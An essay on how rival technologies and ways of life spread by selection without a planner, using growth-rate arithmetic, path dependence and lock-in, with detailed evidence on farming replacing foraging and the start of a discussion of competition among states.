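# Selection among rival technologies and cultures, and whether change that nobody plans can lock in its outcomes

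## What selection without a planner means and when it locks in an outcome

Over the past eleven thousand years or so, farming replaced foraging across most of the habitable world, states absorbed peoples who had lived without them, and factories took over work that people used to do at home. Nobody planned these changes. One explanation is selection: rival technologies and ways of life coexist, some spread faster than others, and eventually almost only the faster ones remain. By then, going back may no longer be practical. Some people now argue along the same lines that advanced AI will arrive whether or not most people want it, which is one reason to check how well selection explains older cases.

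In *No One Rules The World*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that new technology has mostly appeared "whenever someone somewhere has wanted it enough", whatever everybody else thought. He was answering an objection he kept hearing at talks about his book on the far future, that most people would reject such a future and would therefore stop it, by revolution if necessary. By that logic, farming and industry must have had majority support too. Hanson argues that these changes never needed it, though he does not show that majorities opposed them. In his view, people only dimly understand their options, and even when they do understand them, they have to act together through large organisations, which he calls "weak, random, expensive, and out of control".

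This claim is asserted without worked cases, and it depends heavily on the word "mostly." It is also about how technologies appear, whereas selection is a theory about how they spread. One stubborn inventor with some money can make a technology appear, but it spreads only if a great many people adopt it or its users out-breed or out-fight everyone else.

### Local choices and an unchosen sum

Even when nobody plans an outcome, people still plan many of the actions that lead to it, such as farming a field or fighting a war. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, sort the causes of cultural change by whether they work through somebody's decisions. They call inventing, teaching, voting and picking the better of two methods agentic. Non-agentic causes work without such decisions, as when people with certain habits survive more often than people without them.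 War is a mixture, because political elites often choose to fight but don't choose which side's institutions survive.

*Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* (Richerson and Boyd, 2001) describes individual choice as marginal. People learn most of what they do by imitating others, with a slight bias towards what seems to work, and occasionally invent something. Each choice is short-sighted and has little effect on its own, but over many rounds of copying across a whole population, the small biases add up to a powerful force in a direction that none of the choosers had in mind.

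A planner here means an actor who both intends the large-scale outcome and has the power to bring it about. Such actors are rare. Steering, which is much weaker, is deliberate action that changes which variant wins, when it wins, or in what form. There can be plenty of steering without a planner. For example, after the two world wars, governments set up the League of Nations and then the United Nations to keep states from settling disputes by conquest. Richerson and colleagues judge that these efforts have had some success, though far from complete.

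### Three ingredients and three channels

Selection requires rival variants, which may be tools, practices, institutions or whole ways of life. People have to pass these variants on, and some have to persist longer or spread faster than others, so that their shares change.

Maize shows all three at work. Cooks in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash before mashing it into dough. As Nunn recounts in *History as evolution* (2021), the alkaline water helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease common among people who live mainly on maize. The cooks who kept up the practice did not know this. Richerson and Boyd add that many African populations have eaten maize as a staple for centuries, and none of them reinvented the treatment. People needed somebody to copy the practice from, however useful it was.

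Variants spread in three ways. The first is births, where the holders of a variant leave more surviving descendants who keep it. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the example of insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which he says have been doubling every twenty years. The second is imitation, where outsiders adopt the variant. Railways took up the diesel locomotive because other railways had done well with it, but slowly. Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports that, of thirty randomly chosen railroads the economist Edwin Mansfield examined, more than 70% needed over eight years to convert fully. The third is conquest, where the holders of one variant defeat, absorb or expel the holders of another. Only a couple of centuries ago, Chinese and Russian armies with firearms defeated the last pastoral and hunting tribes of inner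 Eurasia.

Real cases rarely fit into a single category. Richerson and Boyd divide competition between societies slightly differently, into economic competition, political or military competition, and a contest for hearts and minds, and they expect all three to run at once. During Asia's long encounter with Western power, for example, China, Japan and India kept or regained their independence by borrowing techniques and forms of organisation from the West. They imitated the West because of the threat of conquest.

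The variety and unequal survival that selection needs can also run short. Hanson thinks that selection among whole cultures has weakened badly. On his account, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures three hundred years ago, and war, famine and disease regularly wiped some of them out. Today, he argues, one elite culture spans most of the world and cultures hardly ever die, which leaves differences in fertility as the main remaining pressure. By contrast, he sees record rates of innovation in inventions and business practices, because one firm can vary them without asking anybody. He made the argument again in a September 2026 post titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. His diagnosis of modern culture is speculative, and he hedges it with "plausibly" more than once, but the underlying logic is sound. Without variety or unequal survival, customs will keep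 changing, but not through selection.

### How this differs from selection on genes

The comparison with biology is useful up to a point. A person gets genes from two parents at conception, but picks up a culture over about two decades from parents, teachers, friends, rivals and strangers. A useful habit can therefore spread through a population within a generation, and a habit can spread even if it leads people to have fewer children.

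Genetic mutations also arise without regard to whether they help, whereas people invent on purpose and can copy what others work out. New cultural variants are therefore better than random guesses on average, though plenty of deliberate innovations are useless. Cultural variants can blend, since a learner can combine half of one neighbour's method with half of another's and add something new. Richerson and Boyd doubt that culture comes in neat particles like genes, and they avoid the word "meme" for this reason. Blending makes it hard to count each variant's share. Japan's army after its borrowings could be counted as a Western variant, a Japanese one or something new, and the choice changes which variant "won".

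### The arithmetic of a constant advantage

Suppose that two variants compete and that the numbers of their holders grow at constant rates of r1 and r2 a year. Let p be the share of the first. The odds p/(1−p) are just the holders of the first variant divided by the holders of the second, so after t years

p/(1−p) = (starting odds) × exp((r1 − r2)t)

Only the difference between the two variants' growth rates matters, so the losing variant may grow the whole time and still end up with a negligible share.

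For a share to rise from 1% to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the number of years needed is 9.19 divided by the yearly advantage. An advantage of 0.1% a year takes about 9,200 years, 2% takes 460, and 20% takes 46. Nobody living through the slowest of these changes would notice it, which may help explain why people did not resist.

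Hanson's religious groups, the Amish and Haredim, double every twenty years, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. If the rest of the world's population stayed constant, a group growing at that rate would go from 1% to 99% of the total in about 265 years. Both groups are far below 1% today, and each factor of ten below it adds about 66 years. Hanson's claim that they would come to dominate the world in a few centuries is therefore arithmetically sound, but it rests on the shaky assumptions that their birth rates will hold up all that time and that their children will stay in the group.

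The same equation describes industrial technologies well. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, fitted it to 17 cases in which a new product displaced an old one. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, explains how to test the fit by plotting the odds (the new product's share divided by the old one's) on a logarithmic scale against time. A constant advantage appears as a straight line, and most of Fisher and Pry's cases fall close to one. Fisher and Pry measured speed by the "takeover time", the years a new product takes to go from a 10% share to a 90% share. Open-hearth steelmaking took 42 years to displace the Bessemer process, which implies an advantage of roughly 10% a year. The basic oxygen furnace displaced the open hearth in 10.5 years, an advantage of about 42% a year.

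The main outliers were in rubber. Synthetic rubber received heavy support during the Second World War, and its share departed from the line. If the advantage is constant, a one-off effort that doubles a variant's odds brings every later milestone forward by 0.69 divided by the advantage, which is 35 years at an advantage of 2% a year and about three and a half years at 20%. A one-off effort that halves the odds delays the milestones by the same amount. Neither effort changes which variant wins. Changing the winner requires a lasting change in the advantage itself, through a tax, a ban or a better rival.

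### When being common is itself an advantage

In the form that shows the rate of change, the first equation is dp/dt = s·p(1−p), where s stands for r1 − r2. Now let the advantage depend on how common the variant already is. The simplest way is to replace the constant s with a(p − p\*), which gives

dp/dt = a·p(1−p)(p − p\*)

If a is positive and p\* is between 0 and 1, a variant whose share is above p\* has an advantage and grows until it has everything, while below p\* it has a disadvantage and shrinks to nothing. The starting share therefore decides the outcome. If two countries have identical tastes and technology and a threshold of one half, a variant that starts at 49% in one and 51% in the other will disappear from the first and take over the second.

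The usual reason for an advantage of this sort is increasing returns, meaning that each new adopter makes a technology more valuable or cheaper for the next. Coordination is the purest case. Drivers care little which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Sweden switched from left to right to match its neighbours, and Richerson and Boyd note that the change was far from simple to arrange, even though most people could agree it was worth making. They think most social institutions, from money to the rules of marriage, have a strong element of coordination.

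A variant that is better in its own right needs fewer users before it starts to win, so its threshold p\* is lower. If it is good enough, p\* drops to zero or below, and the variant wins from any starting point, as it would under the first equation. This distinguishes convergence, in which the same variant wins from almost any starting point, from path dependence, in which the winner depends on early events because being common is itself an advantage.

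Under convergence, steering mostly changes when the outcome arrives, unless someone keeps it up indefinitely. Under path dependence, a small push can permanently determine the winner if it comes early. With a threshold of one half and a set at 0.2, for example, a variant at 51% has an advantage of only 0.2% a year and needs about 46 years to reach 60%. It then goes from 60% to 90% in the next 38. At the start, when little seems to be happening, an opponent could reverse the result by winning back just over one percentage point, but by the end the opponent would have to win back more than forty.

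In the third case, a is negative, so being common is a disadvantage and the two variants settle into a stable mix at p\*. Nunn gives an example in which the variants are ways of deciding what to do. Some people work out the best action for themselves, which takes effort, and others avoid the effort by copying somebody from the previous generation. Copying works less well as more people do it, because fewer of the people being copied have worked out the action for themselves. If the right action is worth 1, the effort of working it out subtracts 0.5, and the environment is redrawn in one generation out of ten, the population settles at about 89% copiers. The average payoff is then 0.5, exactly what it would be if nobody copied. So, at least in this simple model, a habit can spread to nine people in ten and leave the society no better off. Nunn notes that society does gain when copiers can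 also improve on what they copy.

It can be hard to tell from the historical record whether societies are converging on one outcome or settling into different ones. Richerson and Boyd compare the two cases to climbing. Societies that differ today may all be climbing a single hill from different starting points, in which case they will end up alike. Or the landscape may have many separate peaks, in which case even societies that began close together will drift apart. The differences seen at any one time are consistent with both. Richerson and Boyd hold that once the climate allowed agriculture, competition made it compulsory in the long run, which is a case of convergence. But they believe that at least part of the variety in social institutions comes from slow movement over a landscape with many peaks.

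### Winning and lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which leaving the established variant would require more from the people concerned than they can or will give, even if many of them would prefer another. It needs a separate cause, because nothing in the first equation holds a winner in place. Even a variant with a 99% share loses ground if a better rival appears and the advantage changes sign. Open-hearth steel lost its market to the basic oxygen furnace about four times as fast as it had won it from the Bessemer process.

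Increasing returns are one such cause, because whoever leaves first loses the benefits of making the same choice as everyone else. Richerson and Boyd mention an American university that had adopted the quarter system thirty years earlier. Many faculty members recognised that this had been a mistake and would have preferred semesters. No outside power prevented a switch, but the faculty voted against it because even many who favoured semesters expected the change itself to be expensive and unpredictable.

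The other cause of lock-in is that a winning variant can change the conditions that the old way depended on. In what Richerson and Boyd call a competitive ratchet, a society that gets more food from its land soon has more people, who cannot all live on the old yield. Population growth usually keeps the ratchet from slipping back. Knowledge does too, because someone usually remembers the advanced technique even when most people have lost it. But Europe slipped back several notches in its Dark Ages and took a few hundred years to recover. This kind of lock-in can follow either convergence or path dependence, so knowing how a variant won is not enough to tell how hard it will be to abandon.

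### Is the explanation circular?

An old complaint about explanations of this sort is that they are circular, because they attribute a variant's spread to its fitness and then define the fittest variants as the ones that spread. The complaint is correct when the only evidence of an advantage is that the variant won, and it applies to a good deal of loose talk about cultural evolution.

A well-fitting curve does not explain why a takeover happened. Fisher and Pry's model takes its rate from the same shares it describes, so it can only summarise a takeover and perhaps forecast the rest of one. Metcalfe makes the broader point that nobody can infer the process from the shape of the curve, since different processes can produce much the same S. Peterka briefly gives an example. Steel production in the Soviet Union followed the same kind of curve as steel production elsewhere, even though the Soviet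 Union had a planning ministry.

Explaining an outcome by selection is not circular if the advantage can be measured independently of the outcome. Richerson and colleagues suggest that Polynesian voyagers with better boats more often survived to pass on their designs. The seaworthiness of those hulls could be tested without knowing which ones had spread. Mansfield did something close to this for industry. In a 1961 study of 12 innovations in four industries, he estimated how fast firms adopted each one, then tested whether the speeds matched its cost and profitability. By Metcalfe's account, those two factors explained about nine tenths of the variation. The sample was small and Mansfield was cautious about the quality of his data, but his explanation could have failed the test, so it was not a tautology. Peterka went further, using nuclear power as his example to show how to calculate from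 a new technology's costs how fast it would spread, before it had much of a market.

As Metcalfe also notes, costs and profits change as a technology spreads, because suppliers learn and expand, and the old rival often improves under pressure. An advantage measured late may therefore be a result of the spread rather than its cause. Early measurements are more useful, and under increasing returns they are almost indispensable.

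Richerson and Boyd suggest another test, which is to look at failures. Nearly every theory of human behaviour, including rational choice and plain functionalism, predicts that people will do sensible things, so sensible behaviour does not show which theory is right. The theories differ in which mistakes they predict people will make and keep making. For selection without a planner, the most informative cases are those in which the winning variant was worse for many of the people who lived under it.

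Three questions apply to any historical case. What advantage did the winning variant have, measured by something other than its victory? How much did it spread by births, by imitation and by conquest? What, if anything, made it hard to go back?

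## Farming: how a harder way of life replaced foraging

People began farming independently in many places. Lenton and Scheffer (2023), in *Spread of the cycles*, a paper on the great transitions in human history, count at least six to ten such places within the last twelve thousand years. Ellis, Magliocca and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving the Anthropocene*, count about twenty separate domestications of plants and animals.

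So many origins suggest convergence, but farming may not have won because it was a better way to make a living. In many regions, the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers, as the economist Samuel Bowles wrote in New Scientist (2011). Bowles didn't think the skeletal evidence could settle the matter, because people who live crowded together with their animals may fall ill even if they produce food efficiently. So he tried to measure the efficiency directly.

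### Calories for an hour's work

Bowles, in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), compared how many calories people get from an hour of work in each way of life. Nobody can time a Stone Age harvest, so he used records of more recent foragers and of farmers who worked with hand tools, many of them where land was plentiful. He left out anyone with guns, motors or draught animals. For cultivated plants he calculated

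calories per hour = K·f·c·μ / [H(p + s(1 + δd))]

The top line is the food. K is the harvest in kilograms, f is the fraction left to eat after processing, c is the calories per kilogram, and μ is a discount for the risk of bad years. The bottom line is the work. H is the hours spent in the field, p is the hours of husking and grinding for each hour in the field, and s allows for the extra grain farmers must grow to replace seed and storage losses. Farmers also work months before they eat, so the formula gives earlier work more weight, where d is the delay in years and δ is the yearly discount rate.

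Risk matters because a family that depends on two crops has fewer fallbacks than one that eats many wild species. Bowles estimated that bad years hurt farmers as much as losing 8% of their average yield would, and foragers as much as losing 2%. He based this on how much maize harvests varied in south-western Colorado between the years 600 and 1300, and on how many surviving children Kenyan women with different amounts of land had.

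| Mean kilocalories per hour of total work | Cultivated | Wild | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for risk or delay | 1,041 | 1,662 | 0.63 |
| A forager deciding whether to plant a little | 954 | 1,628 | 0.59 |
| A group of farmers against a group of foragers | 951 | 1,628 | 0.58 |

Most of the known biases make early farming look better compared with foraging than it was. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops that their ancestors had improved over thousands of years. About 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with 76% for modern domesticated einkorn. Recent foragers mostly live on poor land, because farming societies long ago pushed foragers off the rich coasts and riverbanks. The first farmers probably had more land per worker than recent farmers, which biases the comparison against farming, so Bowles raised all the farming figures by 7.9%.

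The forager figures are few and vary widely, with a standard deviation of 590. The unadjusted gap is significant at the 0.5% level in one statistical test but only at the 7.8% level in another. Bowles therefore has good reason to deny that farming clearly gave better returns, but the evidence for an exact three-fifths ratio is weaker.

### Why start, and why carry on?

Foragers can benefit from planting a few seeds even if farming yields less per hour on average than foraging. Full-time foragers spend their last few hours of work on the least rewarding plants and animals they take, and cultivation only has to yield more than those hours do. Bowles finds this a convincing explanation of why the first farmers farmed a little, as many societies did for a very long time.

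But the same reasoning makes it harder to explain why families gave up foraging entirely. As a family farms more, it gives up the least rewarding foraging first and keeps the most rewarding, while its new fields are further away or on poorer soil. By this logic, families should have stopped expanding their farms well before they gave up foraging.

Farming also faced a social obstacle. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared food widely, so anyone who cleared and planted a plot might have had to give most of the crop to the rest of the camp. Secure property rights in crops would have solved this, but foragers had little use for such rules because most wild food is too scattered and mobile to be worth fencing off. Farming may therefore have had a threshold, benefiting each family more once its neighbours farmed too.

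Bowles explains this by separating the first groups to farm from the later spread of farming. Weather, soils and wild food vary so much that a few groups probably lived where farming was the better option. Farming could then spread without making anyone's work lighter. Farmers moved less, which made children easier to raise. They also had stores and livestock worth stealing, which may have led them to invest more in weapons, and with their greater numbers they could then encroach on their neighbours. Both mechanisms are suggestions, and he does not test either with his calorie data.

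### The population ratchet

Lenton and Scheffer describe the first of these mechanisms as a sequence. When people are few, foraging brings in more per hour than farming. As their numbers grow, each extra hour of hunting or gathering brings in less, because they are all working the same woods and rivers. An extra hour of farming keeps bringing in roughly the same amount as long as there is spare land to clear. At some density, a little farming alongside foraging becomes worthwhile. At this stage, people can still stop planting if the population falls or the game returns.

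Farming also packs more edible species into each square kilometre. Ellis and colleagues estimate that even the best hunting and gathering could feed no more than a dozen people per square kilometre, and that the world might have supported a few tens of millions of foragers. Agricultural societies have supported hundreds of millions of people for millennia.

Settling down then helps the population grow to fill the extra room. Parents who stay in one place can have larger families than parents who move camp. Children can do useful work in fields, which they rarely can in foraging, and a larger population contains more people who might invent something. Each of these effects increases the food supply or the population, and a larger population relies more heavily on farming. Lenton and Scheffer call this a reinforcing feedback loop. The check that Malthus described works against it, because each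 additional person leaves less for everybody else.

Farming becomes locked in once the population exceeds what foraging could feed. Suppose a valley can support 1,000 foragers or 5,000 farmers. If 800 people live there, they can all go back to foraging. If 3,000 do, any one family can still go back, but they can't all do it unless 2,000 people leave or die. Leaving also requires somewhere to go, and farmers reduce the options nearby by burning forest to clear land. Their animals eat the saplings, so the forest doesn't grow back and nearby foragers have less to live on.

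This explains how people could become trapped without anyone making a foolish decision. Every family can gain by planting more or having another child, but together those choices remove an option that all of them used to have. According to Guzman and Weisdorf (2015), once fertility had returned to its original level, farmers outnumbered their foraging ancestors but were worse fed and worked longer hours.

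### Selection among feedback loops

Lenton and Scheffer go further and treat whole feedback loops as the competitors. A herding society, for example, consists of people, livestock, grass and fire. People burn the forest, grass grows, livestock graze and keep the trees from returning, and the livestock feed more people. Neither the people nor the livestock could do this alone. If this loop expands faster than the loops that sustain a forest-dwelling society, pasture replaces forest.

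The idea has some merit because the competing unit then includes the things that kept farming in place, such as cleared land and domesticated animals. A count of how many people believed in farming would leave them out.

Lenton and Scheffer say they are "agnostic" about whether this is natural selection. Their main doubt is whether anything passes a loop on faithfully. People can teach each other how to herd, but the strength of a whole loop doesn't belong to any single person, animal or field, and they regard it as an open question how that information could pass from one period to the next. They also count deliberate invention as a departure from Darwin's scheme. Either way, farming only has to spread faster or last longer than foraging to gain share at its expense.

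A more serious limit is that their diagrams combine existing hypotheses without testing them. Only one of their farming loops, the one between innovation and population, comes with an estimate of its strength, a gain of about 0.25 from a comparison of pre-industrial societies. One could draw a diagram full of plus signs for almost any way of life after it had succeeded. The ratchet argument needs evidence that farmers had more surviving children than foragers, or at least that their land supported more people.

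### Did farmers have more surviving children?

The Agta of the Philippines are a rare case in which researchers can observe something like the transition to farming. About a thousand of them lived in the Palanan municipality of Luzon in 2013–14, some in mobile camps and some in permanent ones, fishing, hunting, gathering and cultivating a little. *Demography of grandmothering* gives a total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates) of 7.7 for settled mothers, who cultivated more, and 6.6 for mobile mothers, who foraged more. Settled Agta suffered more disease and more deaths, but the extra births outnumbered the extra deaths, so mothers who moved towards farming had more surviving children.

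With equal survival and generations of 27 years, 7.7 births against 6.6 would give a growth advantage of nearly 0.6% a year. A variant with that advantage would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 1,600 years. The extra deaths reduce the advantage, and it disappears if settled children are 14% less likely to survive to adulthood. That is a small margin in a population where more than a third of children die before the age of fifteen.

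The Agta are also a modern people with wage labour and trade, and some of the settled camps have wells or churches, so this single case is weak evidence about the Stone Age. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Classifying the societies by how they got their food predicted little about fertility. The estimates were 4.6 births per woman in hunter-gatherer societies, 5.6 with simple farming and 4.1 with intensive farming, with wide and overlapping ranges. The pattern was clearer among individual women. A woman one standard deviation above the average in the share of her work that went into farming had about 0.33 more children. The same increase in foraging went with 0.35 fewer, though that estimate is less certain and could be zero. The link with farming was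 weak in several societies that already farmed intensively and stronger among foragers and simple farmers, which are roughly the groups in which the ratchet would have to operate.

Prehistoric cemeteries provide similar evidence. A high proportion of young skeletons suggests a high birth rate, and the demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared this proportion across 200 cemeteries. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, he found that fertility rose fairly abruptly after farming arrived in the northern hemisphere. He estimated that it jumped in the Levant from 4.5 births per woman to 10, well above even the settled Agta's rate. But such cemeteries are a much better guide to birth rates than to death rates, and population growth depends on both.

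### A faster rate or a higher ceiling

The best evidence against a lasting growth advantage for farmers comes from *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016). Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable rubbish, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each period is a rough measure of population. Zahid and colleagues used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, corrected for the decay of old material, and estimated that the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. At that rate, a population doubles in about 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same long-term rate.

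They also show that such slow growth is very sensitive to small changes in births. At the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, growth of 0.04% requires 4.11 births per woman, and raising that to 4.15 doubles the growth rate. If farming added about two births per woman, as some of the cemetery research suggests, either the increase was brief or deaths rose almost exactly enough to offset it. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary on the paper, Bettinger (2016) calls population growth perhaps the most telling measure of evolutionary success. By that measure, the Wyoming and Colorado foragers did as well as Europe's farmers.

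Still, populations with the same average growth over several thousand years can have very different histories. A population that grows at 1% a year for 160 years multiplies fivefold. If it then stays flat for the rest of a 4,000-year period, its average growth over the whole period is 0.04% a year, the same as if it had grown by 0.04% every year.

Something like this boom and stall appears in the archaeological record. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared cemetery data with radiocarbon dates and found in both that populations grew faster after farming was introduced. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes two stages in Bocquet-Appel's theory. Births rise first, and the population grows by 1% to 2% a year. Then infections, poor diets and early weaning push up deaths until growth stops. In the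 central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports growth from about 8,100 years ago, a peak around 7,500 years ago and then a thousand-year decline. In Kyushu, in southern Japan, the population growth rate changed about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*.

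A higher population ceiling can therefore make the ratchet work, but only together with these booms. If foragers and farmers both grow at 0.04% a year, neither gains share. Even if the foragers have filled their land and stopped growing, farmers who continue at 0.04% need about 23,000 years to go from 1% to 99% of the population, roughly twice as long as farming has existed. At 1% a year, they need about 900 years.

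Forager populations could also grow quickly. Present-day foragers who live on wild food often grow by more than 1% a year, a rate that can't be sustained over thousands of years. The difference is that farming populations can grow larger before they stop. When farmers arrive in a valley that foragers have already filled, they are still far below the number that their fields could support, so they can grow quickly there while the foragers can't. Their grandchildren can do the same in the next valley.

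The ceiling on forager numbers was not fixed, however. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year for 7,000 years, which multiplied their population about eighteenfold. Ellis and colleagues note that foragers who had depleted their favourite prey learned to eat a wider range of species, so the same land could feed more of them. *Post-invasion demography of prehistoric humans in South America* reports, in an abstract reprinted by the blog Desdemona Despair, that domesticated plants and animals made little difference to how many people the continent could support until settled life became widespread there, about 5,000 years ago. The ratchet may have depended on settled life at least as much as on domestication.

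### Migrants and converts in Europe

If farming spread because farmers multiplied and moved, their genes should have spread with it, whereas local ancestry should have survived if foragers mostly copied the new methods. Ancient DNA is better evidence than pots or grain for distinguishing these explanations, because foragers could have acquired pots and grain by trade.

In Europe the migrants clearly mattered more. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) uses mathematical models, simulations of individual people and ancient DNA to estimate how often foragers took up farming or had children with farmers. A Penn State news release about the research, *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration*, puts mating between the two groups at less than 3%. Foragers took up farming so rarely that it "had almost no effect" on how quickly farming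 spread, according to Christian Huber, a biologist on the team.

This fits with modern Europeans still having 10–15% hunter-gatherer ancestry, because small additions accumulate. If two people in every thousand joined from outside each generation, they would contribute about 14% of the ancestry after 2,000 years. Later migrations also changed the mixture, so this is only an illustration. Such accumulation also means that a large share of local ancestry does not rule out migration. A moving population that takes in 1% locals per generation would replace about two fifths of its original ancestry in fifty generations.

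Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the same expansion and compared the results with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people. In each region along the continental route, farmers mixed more with local foragers over time. The researchers estimate that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure that is usually well below a headcount, was about five times that of the foragers, as one would expect if farming had a higher population ceiling. They also infer that occasional long-distance moves sped up the expansion and that competition with foragers was limited. The European evidence therefore favours births followed by migration as the main cause of the spread, with little sign that imitation or violent displacement played the larger part. However, genomes are a poor record of violence,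 and farmers could have displaced foragers without fighting them by clearing the best land.

Imitation played a larger part closer to where farming began. *Out-of-Anatolia* (2025) uses 30 new ancient genomes from western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and finds that local foragers there adopted farming practices while other people arrived from the east and mixed with them. Their descendants then established the first farming societies of south-eastern Europe. The expansion therefore began partly by imitation and continued mainly by migration. Europe is by far the best-studied case, and rice in Japan or crops in the Americas may not have spread by the same mix of imitation and migration.

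### People who stopped, mixed or refused

Farmers of Anatolian descent settled in what is now the southern Netherlands around 5500 BCE, but most communities in the rivers and wetlands of the Rhine–Meuse delta went on hunting, fishing and gathering long afterward, according to Archaeology News. They knew about farming, since they exchanged tools and pottery styles with other groups. But they had fish, waterfowl, game, fruit and seeds within a compact area, and the newcomers' way of farming was poorly suited to the wet ground. The delta communities' ancestry remained largely stable for about three thousand years, until the Bell Beaker culture expanded around 2500 BCE.

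The political scientist James Scott, in *Against the Grain*, and the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything*, use cases like this to dispute the story that foragers discovered farming and then moved steadily towards villages, kings and taxes. They argue that people experimented with crops, gave them up again or knowingly refused them, and that many later farmers worked the fields under coercion. Lenton and Scheffer cite both books for historical cases in which farmers went back to foraging.

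The timing supports much of this. Bowles points out that domesticating rice in China may have taken as long as five thousand years, and that many populations produced a little food for long periods without coming to depend on it. Mixed livelihoods still exist. Page and colleagues found that neither the Agta nor the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, has a single dominant way of getting food. Nobody who lived through such a transition would have seen a distinct moment at which to choose farming.

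It is less clear that reversions to foraging refute the ratchet. Lenton and Scheffer's model allows people to go back and forth while their population is below the foraging ceiling, so it is consistent with a society that plants for a few centuries and then stops. But it rules out a dense farming population returning to foraging while keeping its numbers. Testing the model would require checking how crowded societies were when they gave up farming, and whether they had recently lost many people. A long decline like the one in the central Mediterranean, for instance, could have made a return to foraging possible again.

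Foragers could choose to reject farming, and a group with rich enough land could live by that choice for thousands of years. But the choice applied only to the group's own territory and did not stop farmers elsewhere from multiplying. Sooner or later, those farmers' descendants wanted the group's land. Even if most of the world's foragers had rejected farming, they could still have lost most of the world to the minority who adopted it.

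### What people could no longer leave

Coercion explains later farming better than it explains farming's first expansion. Ellis and colleagues, citing Scott, say rulers liked cereals because officials could store, measure and move grain, which also made it easy to tax. But people in western Asia domesticated their main crops between about 11,000 and 9,000 years ago, and the first cities there appeared only about 5,500 years ago. Farmers had reached the Netherlands two thousand years before those cities appeared. Tax collection therefore cannot have driven the early spread of farming, although it later gave rulers good reason to keep people in the fields.

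By then, large populations depended on farming to survive. Individuals could still flee to the hills or join a band of foragers, and small groups could abandon their villages. But there was not enough wild food for everyone to follow them, even if they had wanted to.

That dependence did not commit people to any one political order. Stored wealth made inequality easier, but Lenton and Scheffer, citing Graeber and Wengrow, note that some farming societies actively resisted it. Foragers sometimes had settlements, trade and social ranks where wild food was abundant enough. Villagers who could no longer give up their fields might still have been able to choose whether to obey a chief.

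## States and armies: how rival forms of rule were eliminated

Farmers have lived under village councils, clan heads, priests, merchant cities and emperors, and some have had no ruler at all. Today, sovereign states claim almost all the habitable land on Earth. A sovereign state is a government that has final authority inside fixed borders and that other such governments recognise as sovereign. Many peoples fought to stay out of these states, and few of the others were asked whether they wanted to join.

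In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a general explanation for outcomes like this, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies can organise themselves however they like for a while. But some arrangements bring in more money or win more battles, and societies that neglect them eventually lose territory to a stronger neighbour, come under its rule or copy it. Bertram's earlier *International competition in historical materialism* proposed a similar mechanism for Marxist theory, in which better technology improves a society's chance of surviving among hostile neighbours.

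In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argued that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that a new technology opens. He was replying to opponents of determinism, who often say that technology only opens the door and doesn't force anyone to walk through it. Even if most groups would prefer to ignore a new technology, they have to respond once one group gains an advantage from it.

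### Why determinism looks truer from a distance

Technological determinism is a family of views that hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to criticise each other, so Dafoe tried to sort out what people might reasonably mean by it.

At one extreme, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as a force with its own will. A much milder idea, "technological politics", is that people build their aims into things. The planners of Paris's straight boulevards, for example, wanted cavalry to reach rioters quickly. "Technological momentum" means that sunk costs keep an established system in use, as in American cities laid out for cars. Winner also wrote about unintended consequences, which can change a society in a direction set neither by people nor by any inner logic of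 technology.

These ideas differ on how far people can steer technology. If technological politics is the main influence, whoever designs a system has a good deal of control over its effects. If momentum matters more, people have to act early. Dafoe's adaptationism is more pessimistic, because it predicts that competition will make societies converge on the same few arrangements. He told 80,000 Hours that claims of path dependence in technology are probably overstated. The blog post *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, takes the opposite view. It collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume.

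Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on the scale they study. Those who study particular inventions find people with competing visions making decisions that could have gone otherwise, while those who compare whole civilisations over centuries find broad trends that nobody seems to control. Both groups are right about what they study, and Dafoe compares them to scientists studying water. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on the surface, but someone who records the water level for long enough will find that it follows the moon.

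Time matters so much here because a rare danger becomes likely over a long enough period. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of fighting a war that would destroy it if it lost. Its chance of facing at least one such war is 18% over ten years and 98% over two hundred. A ruler with an outdated army will probably keep the country, but if the army is never modernized, the ruler's descendants will probably lose it within several generations.

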